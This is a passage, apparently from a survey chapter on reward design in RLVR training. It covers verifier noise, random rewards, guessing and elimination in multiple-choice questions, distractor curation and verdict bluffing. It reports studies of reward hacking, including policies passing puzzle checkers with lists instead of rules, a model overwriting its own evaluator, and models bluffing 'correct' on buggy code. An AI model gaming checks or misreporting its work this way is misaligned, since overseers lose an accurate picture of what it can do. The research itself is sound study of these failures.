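Published findings appear to conflict on how much reward error RLVR can tolerate. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and deliberately corrupted the test results. In their main experiment, each time a problem came up, they chose at random whether to invert the results for its whole GRPO group. Training with the clean reward gave an average score of 0.890 on held-out problems. The score stayed within one point of that at noise rates up to 20%, was about two points lower at 30%, and fell substantially at 40%.

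Their explanation is a short piece of algebra. Inverting every reward in a group turns each advantage $A$ into $-A$. If this happens with probability $n$, the expected advantage is

$$(1 - n)A + n(-A) = (1 - 2n)A$$

At 20% noise, the average update still points in the right direction, with 60% of the strength it would have without noise. A group that pushes the policy in the wrong direction on one pass will probably push it in the right direction on the next.

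Zhu and Kang concluded that "noisy data is destructive" from training with wrong reference answers. These errors do not average out, because a wrong key stays wrong on every pass. On such a question, a right answer always earns 0, so $m = 1$ and $J = -f$. If no response ever matches the wrong key, the question has no effect. But Zhu and Kang took their wrong keys from the mistakes of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the same model that they then trained, so they were rewarding mistakes that the model was already inclined to make. The policy often matched the wrong keys, and its average reward was 149% higher than with correct keys.

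Gupta and Joshi resolve the contradiction by pointing out that these experiments differ in what was wrong with the reward. The results are also closer than the titles suggest. Zhu and Kang's policy lost 1.5 points when 10% of the answer keys were wrong, while Plesner and colleagues' policy lost 0.6 points at 10% noise, which is less than the margin of error. Zhu and Kang's headline loss of 8 to 10 points comes from a training set in which every answer key was wrong.

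Both results need qualifying. Plesner and colleagues had only 90 held-out problems, and at 20% noise their 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Whole-group inversion is also a mild form of noise. Inverting the rewards of individual responses at a rate of 10% lowered the best score to 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups at the same rate and 0.900 without noise. $J$ is the same in both cases, but individual inversions scramble the ranking within a group. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, the score rose from 0.540 to about 0.60 in single runs with no noise, 5% noise and 30% noise. That is encouraging for closed-form questions, though it is very little data.

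Tolerance to random noise also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH problems when rewards were flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, even though $J$ is 0.4 at that level and the formula predicts only slower learning.

Training on wrong keys can narrow the range of problems a model can solve, as well as lower its average accuracy. When allowed several attempts per problem, Zhu and Kang's policy trained only on wrong keys solved up to 6.1% fewer problems than the untrained model. With half the keys wrong, none of the five algorithm variants they tested consistently improved on ordinary GRPO. One variant was designed to correct for noise, and they gave it the true error rate, but it assumes that the same rate applies to every question. By contrast, correcting the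 database queries in their 600 BIRD examples raised accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points across five models.

Plesner and colleagues' title is thus too broad, even for their own results. They also replaced the unit tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. The policy's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter model and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter model. With the smaller model, the policy then got worse while the reward from that model kept rising. This resembles the overoptimization in Gao and colleagues' experiments, although Plesner and colleagues did not establish what the policy was exploiting.

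Some persistent false positives do not harm the policy because it never learns to produce them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines real unit tests that pass some wrong programs. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, these false positives raised the training reward by 8.4 points but left accuracy on held-out problems practically unchanged, and their share did not grow over 800 steps. A developer relying on the training reward would still have overestimated the policy's progress.

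### Gaming a deterministic check

In all the faults so far, the verifier makes the wrong decision by its own standard. A policy can also game a check that works as written if the check covers less than the designer wanted.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports reward hacking in a set of logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains, lists which go east and which go west, and asks for a rule that explains the difference, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". Because many rules can be correct and each can be written in several ways, the checker applies the response to the trains in the puzzle and confirms that every direction comes out right, rather than comparing the response with a stored rule. A response that just lists the directions ("train 0 goes east, train 3 goes east" and so on) therefore also passes, although it contains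 no rule.

To detect such responses, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars in 1,000 puzzles, across four tiers of difficulty, and ran the check again. Renaming breaks an answer that lists trains by name, such as train 0, but doesn't affect a rule about a property such as color. Some responses disguised the list by naming every relevant car one by one in the form of a rule, which is harder for a reader to notice. GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, passed the original check with a plain or disguised list on 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles (74%) and found a genuine rule for only about 3% of them. GPT-5 Mini passed with such lists on 59 of the hardest puzzles when set to reason at length, and on none at its lowest setting.

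The evidence linking the shortcut to RLVR is partly circumstantial, because the researchers had to presume how OpenAI's models were trained. None of the models trained without RLVR used the shortcut, but neither did two openly documented models trained with it, OLMo-3 7B and 32B. OLMo-3.1 32B, which had more of the same training, used it 13 times. The full-size GPT-5 used it only four times and solved half of the hardest puzzles properly, so it seems that ability also matters and that models turn to the list mostly when they can't find the rule.

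Helff and colleagues found stronger evidence in a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on the puzzles, one with the original check and one with the renamed version. With the original check, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The original score then kept rising while the score on renamed puzzles leveled off, and by step 500 they were 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. With the renamed check, no gap appeared. Training with the original check can therefore teach a model the shortcut, and a modest change to the check removes the incentive, at least in this kind of puzzle.

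Deterministic checks can be gamed, but they are hardest to game when they cover nearly everything the designer wants. If the only purpose of a multiple-choice question is to get the right letter, exact matching leaves nothing to fake. A rule, a program or a proof can pass the check and still fail to do what the designer wants, and each needs its own version of the renaming trick.

Ordinary bugs in the verifier also make reward hacking possible. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) gives the example of a code verifier that runs only the tests visible to the policy, or that accepts a program's printed output as evidence of correctness. The paper proposes fuzzing, a technique from software security in which developers run the verifier on many odd inputs before training to see which ones wrongly pass. This takes less effort than discovering the bug in a finished model. The worst case is a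 policy that can change the verifier itself. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, was able to overwrite the program that evaluated its code. It cheated in 99.9% of its attempts and solved 1.2% of the problems. But in another environment where cheating was possible, only two of eight models learned to do it through reinforcement learning alone.

### The dispute over random rewards

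A coin-flip reward has $f = m = 0.5$ and $J = 0$, so a policy trained on it should learn nothing. Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that such a policy sometimes improves anyway. As Gupta and Joshi recount, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 MATH problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The effect was much smaller or negative for Llama and OLMo2 models, and it largely vanished on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a newer test.

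Researchers have offered three explanations:

- **Clipping.** GRPO limits how far a single update can change the probability of a token. Shao and colleagues argue that this limit favors whatever the policy already tends to do. For Qwen, that includes reasoning in the style of computer code, which happens to work well on these problems.
- **Contamination.** The model may have seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of a problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the MATH problems, while Llama-3.1-8B managed 3.8%. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
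- **Model strength.** Chen and colleagues calculate that the clipping effect is too small to matter, and report gains for models outside the Qwen family. In their account, a strong model produces few wrong answers that chance could reward, so random rewards do it less harm.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested these explanations on OLMo-2 7B, which has public checkpoints (saved copies) from throughout its training. They used newly generated arithmetic word problems, so the model couldn't have memorized the test questions. Checkpoints from early in pretraining barely improved, even with correct rewards. Later ones improved with correct rewards but not with random ones. Once the model had entered mid-training, a phase with more selective and task-focused data, random rewards could also produce large gains, so contamination can't be the whole explanation.

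Their most informative experiment separates the effect of the model from the effect of the responses it learns from. They took one checkpoint from the end of pretraining and another from shortly afterwards, at the start of mid-training. They had each checkpoint generate a set of responses and gave each response a fixed random reward. They then trained both checkpoints on both sets, 16 times each. On the older checkpoint's responses, the older checkpoint gained 0.6 points on average and the newer one gained 4.5. On the newer checkpoint's responses, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points, respectively. Within each set, both checkpoints learned from the same responses and rewards, so the difference between them must come from something about the starting model rather than the number of wrong answers rewarded by chance.

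In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When the whole prompt was random, accuracy never rose above 23%. The model could not have learned mathematics in any of these runs, because both the questions and the rewards were meaningless. They conclude that the model already had abilities it wasn't fully using, and that the prompt and some lucky updates brought them out.

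One run rose from 13.5% to 80%, but the average gain in that group was only 4.5 points, so most runs must have improved far less or got worse. Picking out the best run also requires testing runs against correct answers, which is the information the reward lacked. The average gains don't have this problem, but they are much smaller. The experiments also don't establish what caused the original Qwen result, where memorized problems may still have played a large part.

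A higher benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a verifier worked. Gupta and Joshi recommend comparing the gain with that from a run on random rewards, using more than one family of models, and testing on problems published after the model. Few studies meet this standard. Of the 46 in their survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Zhu and Kang's mathematics results come from the model at the center of the dispute, although two of their benchmarks are newer than the model. Egashira and colleagues' results are less open to these doubts, because they generated new sums and found the same collapse in OLMo.

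## Guessing and elimination in multiple-choice questions

Someone who knows nothing about astronomy has a one-in-three chance of picking the right letter in the planet question. The checker correctly accepts that letter, but it is poor evidence that the guesser understands orbits. A reward for a correct final answer reached by flawed reasoning is called a spurious reward. Questions with few options produce many spurious rewards, some through luck and some through elimination. Luck mostly slows training, but training can turn elimination into a habit.

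### The arithmetic of a lucky guess

A policy that picks blindly among $k$ options is right with probability $1/k$. The chance that a GRPO group of eight blind guesses contains at least one right answer is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^8$$

For four options this is 1 − 0.75⁸, or 90%. The table also includes a question with a free numerical answer, where a guess might be right 1% of the time. The table's last column assumes that the policy reasons correctly in 20% of its responses, always gets those right, and guesses in the rest.

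| Question | Chance that a guess is right | At least one reward in eight guesses | Exactly one reward in eight guesses | Share of all rewards that are spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 50% | 99.6% | 3% | 67% |
| Four options | 25% | 90% | 27% | 50% |
| Ten options | 10% | 57% | 38% | 29% |
| Free number | 1% | 8% | 7% | 4% |

If only one of eight sampled answers is right, it gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of that size, even if it was a guess. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) warns that rewarding guesses this way can train the policy to guess instead of reason.

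*DAPO* discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, but this does not filter out guessing. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a group is most likely to mix right and wrong answers when the success rate is 50%, which is the rate of blind guessing on a two-option question. The filter would keep 99% of groups made up of such guesses, although they contain no information about reasoning. The same odds apply when developers recast an open task as a choice between two responses, as in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025).

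Even so, blind guessing does limited damage on average. If flawed reasoning counts as a wrong response, uniform guessing has a false positive rate of $1/k$, so $J$ is still 0.75 with four options and 0.5 with two. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proves that GRPO with large enough groups makes correct reasoning more likely on average, provided that correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. In the four-option example, 40% of responses earn a reward. Responses with correct reasoning have an advantage of +1.22, while those with flawed reasoning average −0.31, although those that guess the right answer also get +1.22.

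This only works if the policy sometimes reasons correctly. When a question is far too hard, all eight responses are flawed, and the update reinforces whichever ones happen to guess the correct letter. These random effects should largely cancel out across many such questions. But each question has the same correct letter on every pass through the data, so the policy may eventually memorize it.

### Why elimination is worse

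If the planet question offered (A) the Moon, (B) Mercury and (C) the Sun, a policy could find the answer without knowing anything about the length of a year, because only Mercury is a planet. Unlike a lucky guess, elimination works whenever the options are badly chosen, and the policy controls whether to use it. Responses that eliminate receive more reward on average than responses that guess, so training makes elimination more common, much as it made the word "python" more common in Egashira and colleagues' experiment.

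Elimination can even displace better reasoning. Suppose that calculating the answer succeeds 60% of the time on some set of questions, while crossing out implausible options succeeds 80% of the time. If the policy uses each method in half of its responses, the average reward is 0.7, and the average normalized advantage is −0.22 for calculation and +0.22 for elimination. Training therefore shifts the policy toward elimination, and accuracy rises from 70% to 80%. The decline in calculation lowers accuracy only when the same questions are presented without the options.

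Elimination can be sound reasoning, as when a physician rules out three diagnoses because they conflict with the blood results. It becomes a problem when an option looks wrong for reasons that have little to do with the question.

Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, put luck and elimination into one formula. A spurious reward requires flawed reasoning and then a right letter, so its probability is

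$$P(\text{spurious}) = P(\text{flawed reasoning}) \times P(\text{right letter} \mid \text{flawed reasoning})$$

They model the second factor as

$$P(\text{right letter} \mid \text{flawed reasoning}) = (1 - \lambda)\,s + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of options, $\lambda$ (from 0 to 1) is the weight of random guessing, and $s$ is the policy's systematic preference for the right option over the distractors when its reasoning is flawed. Weak distractors make $s$ large, because the policy rejects them without understanding the question. Strong distractors make $s$ small, because they match common misconceptions and flawed reasoning leads the policy to choose them.

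With $\lambda$ = 0.4, four options, and weak distractors ($s$ = 0.7), flawed reasoning leads to the right letter 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4/4 = 52% of the time, about twice the rate of blind guessing. Adding six equally weak distractors would lower this only to 46%. With strong distractors ($s$ = 0.1), the rate is 16% for four options and 26% for two. A two-option question with a strong distractor can therefore be about as resistant to flawed reasoning as a four-option question is to blind guessing. The formula is more useful for thinking than for measurement, because a right letter doesn't show whether it came from luck or a weak distractor.

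### Shortcuts in training and in finished models

In *Med-RLVR*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) saw shortcuts develop as they used PPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 10,178 questions from medical licensing exams. They started from a base model that had seen no example reasoning. Each response had to put its reasoning and answer in separate marked sections. The reward was 1 for the right letter, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a faulty format.

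They divide the training run into six stages. At first the model did not follow the format, then it followed it at great length, and then it became concise. In the fourth stage, which they call "Direct Answer Hacker", it stated the answer at the start of its reasoning and added a much shorter explanation afterwards. In the fifth, it wrote step-by-step reasoning before the marked section and put little more than the chosen answer inside it. In the last stage, the reasoning moved back inside the marked section, although some responses still used the shortcuts.

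Zhang and colleagues tried to suppress this behavior by penalizing early announcements of the answer, but the model still gave the answer away with different wording. They also tried penalizing wrong answers, which slightly lowered accuracy and increased the shortcuts. They saw similar patterns in a 7-billion-parameter model. They suggest that the list of candidate answers in the prompt causes the behavior, since nobody had reported it for mathematics or code.

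How much of this is reward hacking is debatable. The model may simply have known some of the answers, and the reward never required an argument. Training also helped. Zhang and colleagues report that it roughly matched supervised fine-tuning on the exam questions and beat it by about 8 points on health questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options. However, their fine-tuned model could only output an answer without reasoning, which probably explains some of the gap. Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025), in *Gazal-R1*, trained a 32-billion-parameter medical model by GRPO on multiple-choice questions alone. They also saw the model reach the right letter through illogical or factually wrong reasoning, but didn't measure how often.

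The data on finished models is better. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, with and without the answer options. If a model gets 60% of questions right without options and guesses the rest when given four, it should score 70%, because a quarter of its guesses should be right. The paper defines exploitation as the number of points a model scores above this expected result, so a score of 90% would mean 20 points of exploitation.

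Nearly every model scored higher with options than guessing could explain. Raman and colleagues put the total gain from seeing the options at 30 to 40 points for models above roughly 50 billion parameters. The gain must have been smaller for OpenAI's o3, which was right 77% of the time without the options. One innocent explanation is that a model works out an answer, finds that it isn't on the list and picks the nearest option. This accounted for only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them.

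Models could also find right answers when the researchers showed them only the options, without the question. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B beat chance by 13 points in this test. Reasoning models scored 12.6 points higher than other models, but their lead fell to 5.3 points when "none of the above" sometimes replaced the right answer. The options must therefore contain clues, and models trained to reason are better at using them. Some models may also have seen the benchmark questions in training.

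In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) found that a more recent model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, also scored significantly above chance on questions from six video benchmarks without seeing the videos. They also tested agents that search a video over many steps. On LVBench, a benchmark of long videos, one agent scored 82.3% when it had the options from the start and 79.2% when it saw them only after its search. When it had to write its own answer, two model judges accepted 58.7% and 53.3% of its responses. In this case, the options mostly helped the agent choose and express an answer rather than look for evidence.

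These tests show that the clues exist and that capable models can use them, so a reward based on the letter alone will often reinforce their use. They do not show that RLVR on multiple-choice questions caused the models to exploit the clues, because most of the models had also had many other kinds of training.

### More options

The obvious remedy for guessing is to add options. Guo and colleagues took 9,417 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro and made versions with two, four, six and eight options by keeping the right answer and a random selection of distractors. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B on each version and tested every trained model on every version. The table shows accuracy in percent for some of these combinations.

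| Options in training | Llama, two-option test | Llama, ten-option test | Qwen2, two-option test | Qwen2, ten-option test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 80.3 | 52.4 | 77.6 | 46.7 |
| Four | 80.0 | 56.2 | 72.2 | 48.6 |
| Ten | 77.0 | 58.6 | 68.7 | 50.1 |

The models generally did best when the number of options in training was close to the number in the test. This suggests that lucky guesses were not the main problem, because if they were, training on ten options should have been best on every test. Averaged over all five test formats, Qwen2 scored 58.9% after training on two options and 58.8% after training on ten. Llama scored about 3 points lower with two options than with ten, but its scores differed little among four, six, eight and ten.

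Part of the explanation is that the models learned to favor certain letters. Models trained on two options chose A and B far too often on the ten-option test, although the researchers had distributed the right answers evenly over all ten letters. Training on a mixture of option counts removes the need to predict how many options the test will have, and for Llama it worked about as well as training on the best single count.

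Adding options made the reward more accurate. Guo and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.1 to evaluate the reasoning in a sample of responses, and people checked its judgments. The rate of spurious rewards was 24.1% with two options and 9.5% with ten. If all spurious rewards came from uniform guessing and the share of flawed reasoning stayed the same, the rate would have fallen by a factor of five, to 4.8%. The difference may come from weak distractors, or from more flawed reasoning on the harder version. The large reduction in spurious rewards did little for Qwen2's average accuracy, which suggests that lucky guesses were not the main factor limiting it.

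### Stronger distractors

Guo and colleagues then kept the number of options at two and varied the strength of the wrong one. They had a model answer each ten-option question eight times and defined a wrong option's strength as its share of the model's wrong answers. For example, if the model answers wrongly five times and picks option D in three of those, D has a strength of 0.6. They trained policies on questions that paired the right answer with the strongest, the weakest or a random wrong option, then tested them on questions with ten options.

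Llama reached 49.4% and Qwen2 39.9% when trained with the weakest distractor, 52.4% and 46.7% with a random one, and 53.2% and 47.0% with the strongest. These results support the claim that very weak distractors do harm, but not Guo and colleagues' broader conclusion that strong distractors are critical, since the strongest beat random ones by less than a point. The policies trained on weak distractors quickly got all their sampled answers right on many questions, and their responses became shorter. Weak distractors therefore reward poor reasoning and also waste training on groups of answers that all receive the same reward.

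To improve the distractors in existing data, Guo and colleagues propose Iterative Distractor Curation (IDC). It works as follows:

1. The model that is about to be trained answers the question several times. Distractors that it never picks count as ineffective.
2. Another model writes replacements. A replacement stays if the first model picks it at least once.
3. When every place has an effective distractor, the method tries to replace the weakest with a new one that the model picks more often.
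4. After seven rounds, it selects the version with the most effective distractors and, among those, the one on which the model does worst.

A good distractor must be tempting but wrong, and generating tempting options can produce a second right answer. Among the candidate distractors for 5,000 medical questions, a separate check found 652 that meant the same as the right answer, such as "Vitamin B1" where the key was "Thiamine". Any that the check missed would make the answer checker reject correct responses. The whole procedure took about an hour and a half for some 10,000 questions, compared with 18 to 20 hours for training.

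Guo and colleagues trained both models on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and tested them on five medical benchmarks. They compared IDC with the original questions and with three ways of removing the options:

| Training questions | Average accuracy, Qwen2-7B | Average accuracy, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 39.39 | 48.63 |
| Original options | 40.89 | 49.45 |
| Options removed | 40.83 | 50.46 |
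| Unsuitable questions dropped, options removed from the rest | 40.89 | 50.91 |
| Rewritten by a model as short-answer questions | 40.36 | 50.49 |
| Options improved with IDC | 42.62 | 51.90 |

IDC also reduced spurious rewards on MedQA from 26.0% to 11.0%. The paper's main reported gains of more than 3 points are over the untrained models, and the gains over ordinary training on the original questions are smaller, at 1.7 and 2.5 points. IDC's averages were almost the same in a repeat with three random seeds. However, the averages labelled as ordinary training in that repeat, 39.33 and 48.59, match those of the untrained models in the main results, so the repeat doesn't establish how reliable IDC's advantage over ordinary training is. On law questions, a 14-billion-parameter model averaged 71.1% with IDC and 68.3% with the original options over three runs, but the test set had only about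 100 questions.

The paper's worked example uses a question about a heart murmur that the model originally got right every time. After several rounds of generation and replacement, the final three distractors are identical to the original three. This may be an error in the write-up, or it could be a sign that strength estimates from so few samples are noisy, and that a distractor can fail one round and pass another by chance.

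Raman and colleagues are more skeptical about harder options in general. They compared MMLU with MMLU-Pro, which has more and supposedly better distractors, by measuring how far models could beat chance when shown only the options. Most models beat chance by less on MMLU-Pro, but two Mistral models beat it by more. Reasoning models beat chance on MMLU-Pro by more than other models did on the easier MMLU. This doesn't directly refute IDC, which fits the distractors to one particular model before training. But that model changes as it learns, so a distractor it often picks at the start may be useless later.

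### Giving less weight to questions the policy cannot solve

Another remedy keeps the same questions but changes how much the policy learns from each one. Schumann and Riezler call a question solvable if the policy's true success rate exceeds that of blind guessing. This rate can't be observed, but a group of the policy's answers provides an estimate.

They start from a uniform prior, which treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If $h$ of $G$ sampled answers are right, the updated distribution for the success rate $\mu$ is a Beta distribution, and solvability is the probability that $\mu$ exceeds $1/k$:

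$$p_{\text{solvable}} = P\left(\mu > \frac{1}{k}\right), \qquad \mu \sim \text{Beta}(1 + h,\; 1 + G - h)$$

They then multiply the Dr. GRPO advantage by this probability:

$$A_i = p_{\text{solvable}}\,(r_i - \bar{r})$$

For eight answers to a four-option question, a right answer receives the following advantages:

| Right answers in the group | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | Solvability | Adjusted advantage |
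|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 1.73 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 1.29 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

GRPO and Dr. GRPO both give the most credit to a right answer when it is the only one in its group, which is when it is most likely to be a lucky guess. After the adjustment, the largest advantage goes to right answers in groups with three right answers. Larger groups make the solvability estimate much sharper. One right answer in eight gives a solvability of 0.30, but one in 32 gives about 0.001, so the policy learns almost nothing from that answer.

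Schumann and Riezler tested the idea behind the formula before using it for reinforcement learning. They sampled 32 answers to each question and sorted the questions by how many were right. For each level of difficulty, they fine-tuned a model on 2,000 questions with one right response each. The model learned little from questions it almost never got right, and its gains also tapered off for easy questions. The product of solvability and the share of wrong answers, which measures how much is left to learn, closely matched this pattern.

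They then trained Llama3 1B on AQuA, a set of algebra problems with five options, using 32 answers per question. A language model judged whether the reasoning behind each right answer was correct. The researchers also tested on multiple-choice versions of MATH and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems:

| Training | AQuA: right answers | AQuA: of these, correctly reasoned | MATH: right answers | MATH: of these, correctly reasoned | GSM8K: right answers | GSM8K: of these, correctly reasoned |
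|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 47.0% | 45.1% | 45.7% | 55.6% | 66.0% |
| Dr. GRPO | 58.9% | 63.7% | 62.5% | 46.3% | 77.4% | 71.2% |
| With solvability | 59.5% | 65.0% | 62.6% | 50.0% | 78.2% | 73.5% |

The MATH results show that scoring only the answer letter can hide flawed reasoning. Ordinary training raised accuracy by 17 points, but the share of right answers that had correct reasoning hardly changed. So right answers with flawed reasoning rose from roughly 24% of all responses to 34%, compared with about 31% with the solvability adjustment. On AQuA, however, ordinary training greatly improved the reasoning, in line with the theorem that GRPO favors correct reasoning on average.

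The adjustment improved reasoning by 1.3 to 3.7 points on these tests and by about 5 points when a larger model was trained and tested on the same kind of image question. It changed answer accuracy by less than a point. Each reasoning score is based on a model's judgment of 200 questions, but the improvement was significant in a statistical test across datasets and random seeds. The adjustment also reduced variety, as the adjusted policy was less likely to find the right answer at least once in four attempts. The method discounts rare right answers, including some that are real discoveries rather than lucky guesses.

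The adjustment largely fails to correct for elimination, because the formula compares the policy only with a blind guesser. A policy that can rule out two implausible options and guess between the other two will be right in about four of eight attempts. The question then has a solvability of 0.95, even though the policy never solved it.

Another approach is to check whether the answer follows from the reasoning. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025) shuffles the options after the policy responds, presents the question again with the same reasoning, and adds a reward if the second answer agrees with the first. This should discourage reasoning that is unrelated to the final letter or depends on an option's position. It is less likely to discourage flawed reasons for rejecting an option, since these are usually just as persuasive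 after the option moves from A to C.

### Removing the options

Many developers prefer to remove the options, which makes a blind guess unlikely to succeed and leaves nothing to eliminate. Guo and colleagues report that the developers of Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking-v1.5, two Chinese reasoning models, either dropped multiple-choice questions from their training data or turned them into open ones. They also report that Nemotron-CrossThink converted suitable questions and filtered out those that depend on their options.

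In *FEVO*, Pang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) also converted multiple-choice financial exam questions into free-answer questions. They used DeepSeek-R1 to rewrite them, sometimes turning the options of one question into several new questions. Filtering for clear questions with checkable answers left 32,000. They marked responses mainly with rules, but these could reject correct answers when both the response and the reference were long, so a language model rechecked those rejections. The final model did very well on financial benchmarks. However, it had also been through additional pretraining and fine-tuning, and Pang and colleagues did not compare converted with unconverted questions, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of the conversion.

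Many multiple-choice questions don't work without their options. "Which of these numbers is prime: 21, 23 or 25?" has one answer, but without the list it has infinitely many. When Raman and colleagues removed questions that referred to their options or were incomplete without them, MMLU-Pro shrank from 12,032 questions to 7,130. Some of the remaining questions still had answers that a program could not mark, such as a legal ruling together with the reason for it.

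Conversion also brings back the matching problems that answer letters avoid. With blind guessing among four options, $J$ is 0.75. If removing the options eliminates every false positive but the checker recognizes only 58% of correct answers, as the best one did on Huang and colleagues' general science questions, $J$ falls to 0.58 and the reward becomes less accurate. With the 93% recall that the same study found in mathematics, $J$ would rise to 0.93.

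A model can do the matching instead, but the result then depends on the method. Piercy and colleagues tested Gemini 3.6 Flash on the video benchmark EgoSchema, where it scored 80.6% with options. When it wrote free answers, one model judge accepted 22.6% of them and another accepted 30.2%. When a model instead matched each of the same free answers to the closest original option, the score was 73.9%. A policy trained on these rewards would receive very different feedback depending on which matching method the developer chose.

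Removing the options also removes the distractors. An expert who writes a good distractor identifies a specific mistake, and a policy that picks that option gets no reward. A free-answer question penalizes the same mistake only if the policy makes it unprompted. In Guo and colleagues' comparison, removing the options improved Llama's average by about 1 to 1.5 points over the original questions and made no difference to Qwen2's, while IDC outperformed both the original and the option-free questions on both models.

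That comparison somewhat favors keeping the options, because four of the five benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, and in the earlier experiments models did best on the format they trained on. On PubMedQA, the one benchmark that Guo and colleagues classify as short-answer, Llama scored 78.3% to 78.8% after training without options and 77.6% after IDC. Qwen2 still did best with IDC. A developer whose users will ask questions without options has good reason to remove the options from training questions whose answer is a number or a standard name. For questions that only make sense with a list of options, writing better distractors is more realistic.

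## Yes/no verdicts, bluffing and abstention

So far, every yes-or-no question has come with a stored answer, so a program can mark "yes" and "no" equally well. Without one, the program needs evidence from the response itself, and one verdict may be much easier to support than the other. For example, a response can show that 391 is not prime by including the factorization 17 × 23, which the program can check with one multiplication, but no equally short calculation confirms that 397 is prime.

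Software has the same asymmetry. One failing input proves that a program has a bug, but passing a thousand tests doesn't prove that it is correct, because it might still fail on another input. If the reward relies on tests, the policy can therefore get the reward for answering "correct" on every buggy program whose bug the tests miss, even if it never looked for the bug.

### When an unchecked verdict pays better

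Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, work out when training pushes a policy toward this easy reward. In their setup, the policy reads a program and answers "correct" or "buggy". "Correct" earns $b$ without any check. "Buggy" must come with a counterexample, an input on which the program fails, and earns $r$ if a checker confirms it and nothing otherwise. They call answering "correct" on a buggy program a bluff, and answering "buggy" with a counterexample an attempt.

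If a share $p$ of attempts succeeds, an attempt earns $pr$ on average, while a bluff always earns $b$. Attempts therefore pay better when

$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

With $p = 0.77$ and $b = 1$, $r$ must exceed 1/0.77 = 1.30 for attempts to earn more than bluffs on average. Suppose it is only 1.2 and four of the eight answers in a GRPO group are bluffs. Attempts earn 0.92 on average and bluffs earn 1, so the expected group mean is 0.96. The average advantage is then +0.04 for bluffs and −0.04 for attempts. This small difference favors bluffing in every group that contains both, as long as $p$ stays the same.

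Like Dr. GRPO, this calculation does not divide advantages by the standard deviation. For their main model, Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that dividing would lower the threshold to about $r = b$, but they did not test this.

The comparison also leaves out the programs that really are correct. On those, "correct" is the right verdict, and training should make it more likely. But the same weights produce the verdicts on all programs, so each of these updates also makes "correct" more likely on buggy ones. At the start of training, attempts have to pay enough to overcome this extra pull. Bottman and Oblomkov write the condition as $pr/b > 1 + \kappa$, where $\kappa$ measures the pull from correct programs relative to the push from buggy ones. (Here $p$ gives more weight to programs on which the policy still wavers.)

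For the two code models, the correction roughly doubles the ratio needed at the start, to about 2.1. The correction shrinks as the policy settles on the right verdict for correct programs, because a group of eight identical verdicts does not push the policy either way. A run with a ratio somewhat above 1 should therefore drift toward bluffing at first and recover later, if the policy still makes some attempts by then.

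### A test on logic puzzles

Bottman and Oblomkov first tested the threshold on puzzles that list some facts and if-then rules and ask whether a goal follows from them. The policy can support "derivable" with a proof, and "underivable" with a list of everything that does follow. A program can check both, but the researchers gave a reward of 0.6 for "derivable" without a valid proof, to imitate the code verdict that no test can confirm. When they rewarded only valid proofs and lists, the policy stayed at least 90% honest throughout training.

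The policy was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that had learned the format from examples and succeeded in 77% of its attempts. The control was a "lottery" that rewarded a random 77% of "underivable" answers, whether or not the list was right. At the start of training, the lottery and the checker give the same average reward, but under the lottery a better list doesn't increase the reward. The table shows how often the policy recognized an underivable goal after training; before training, the rate was 99%.

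| $pr/b$ at the start | With the checker | With the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0% in both runs | 0% |
| 0.93 | 35% and 76% | 0% |
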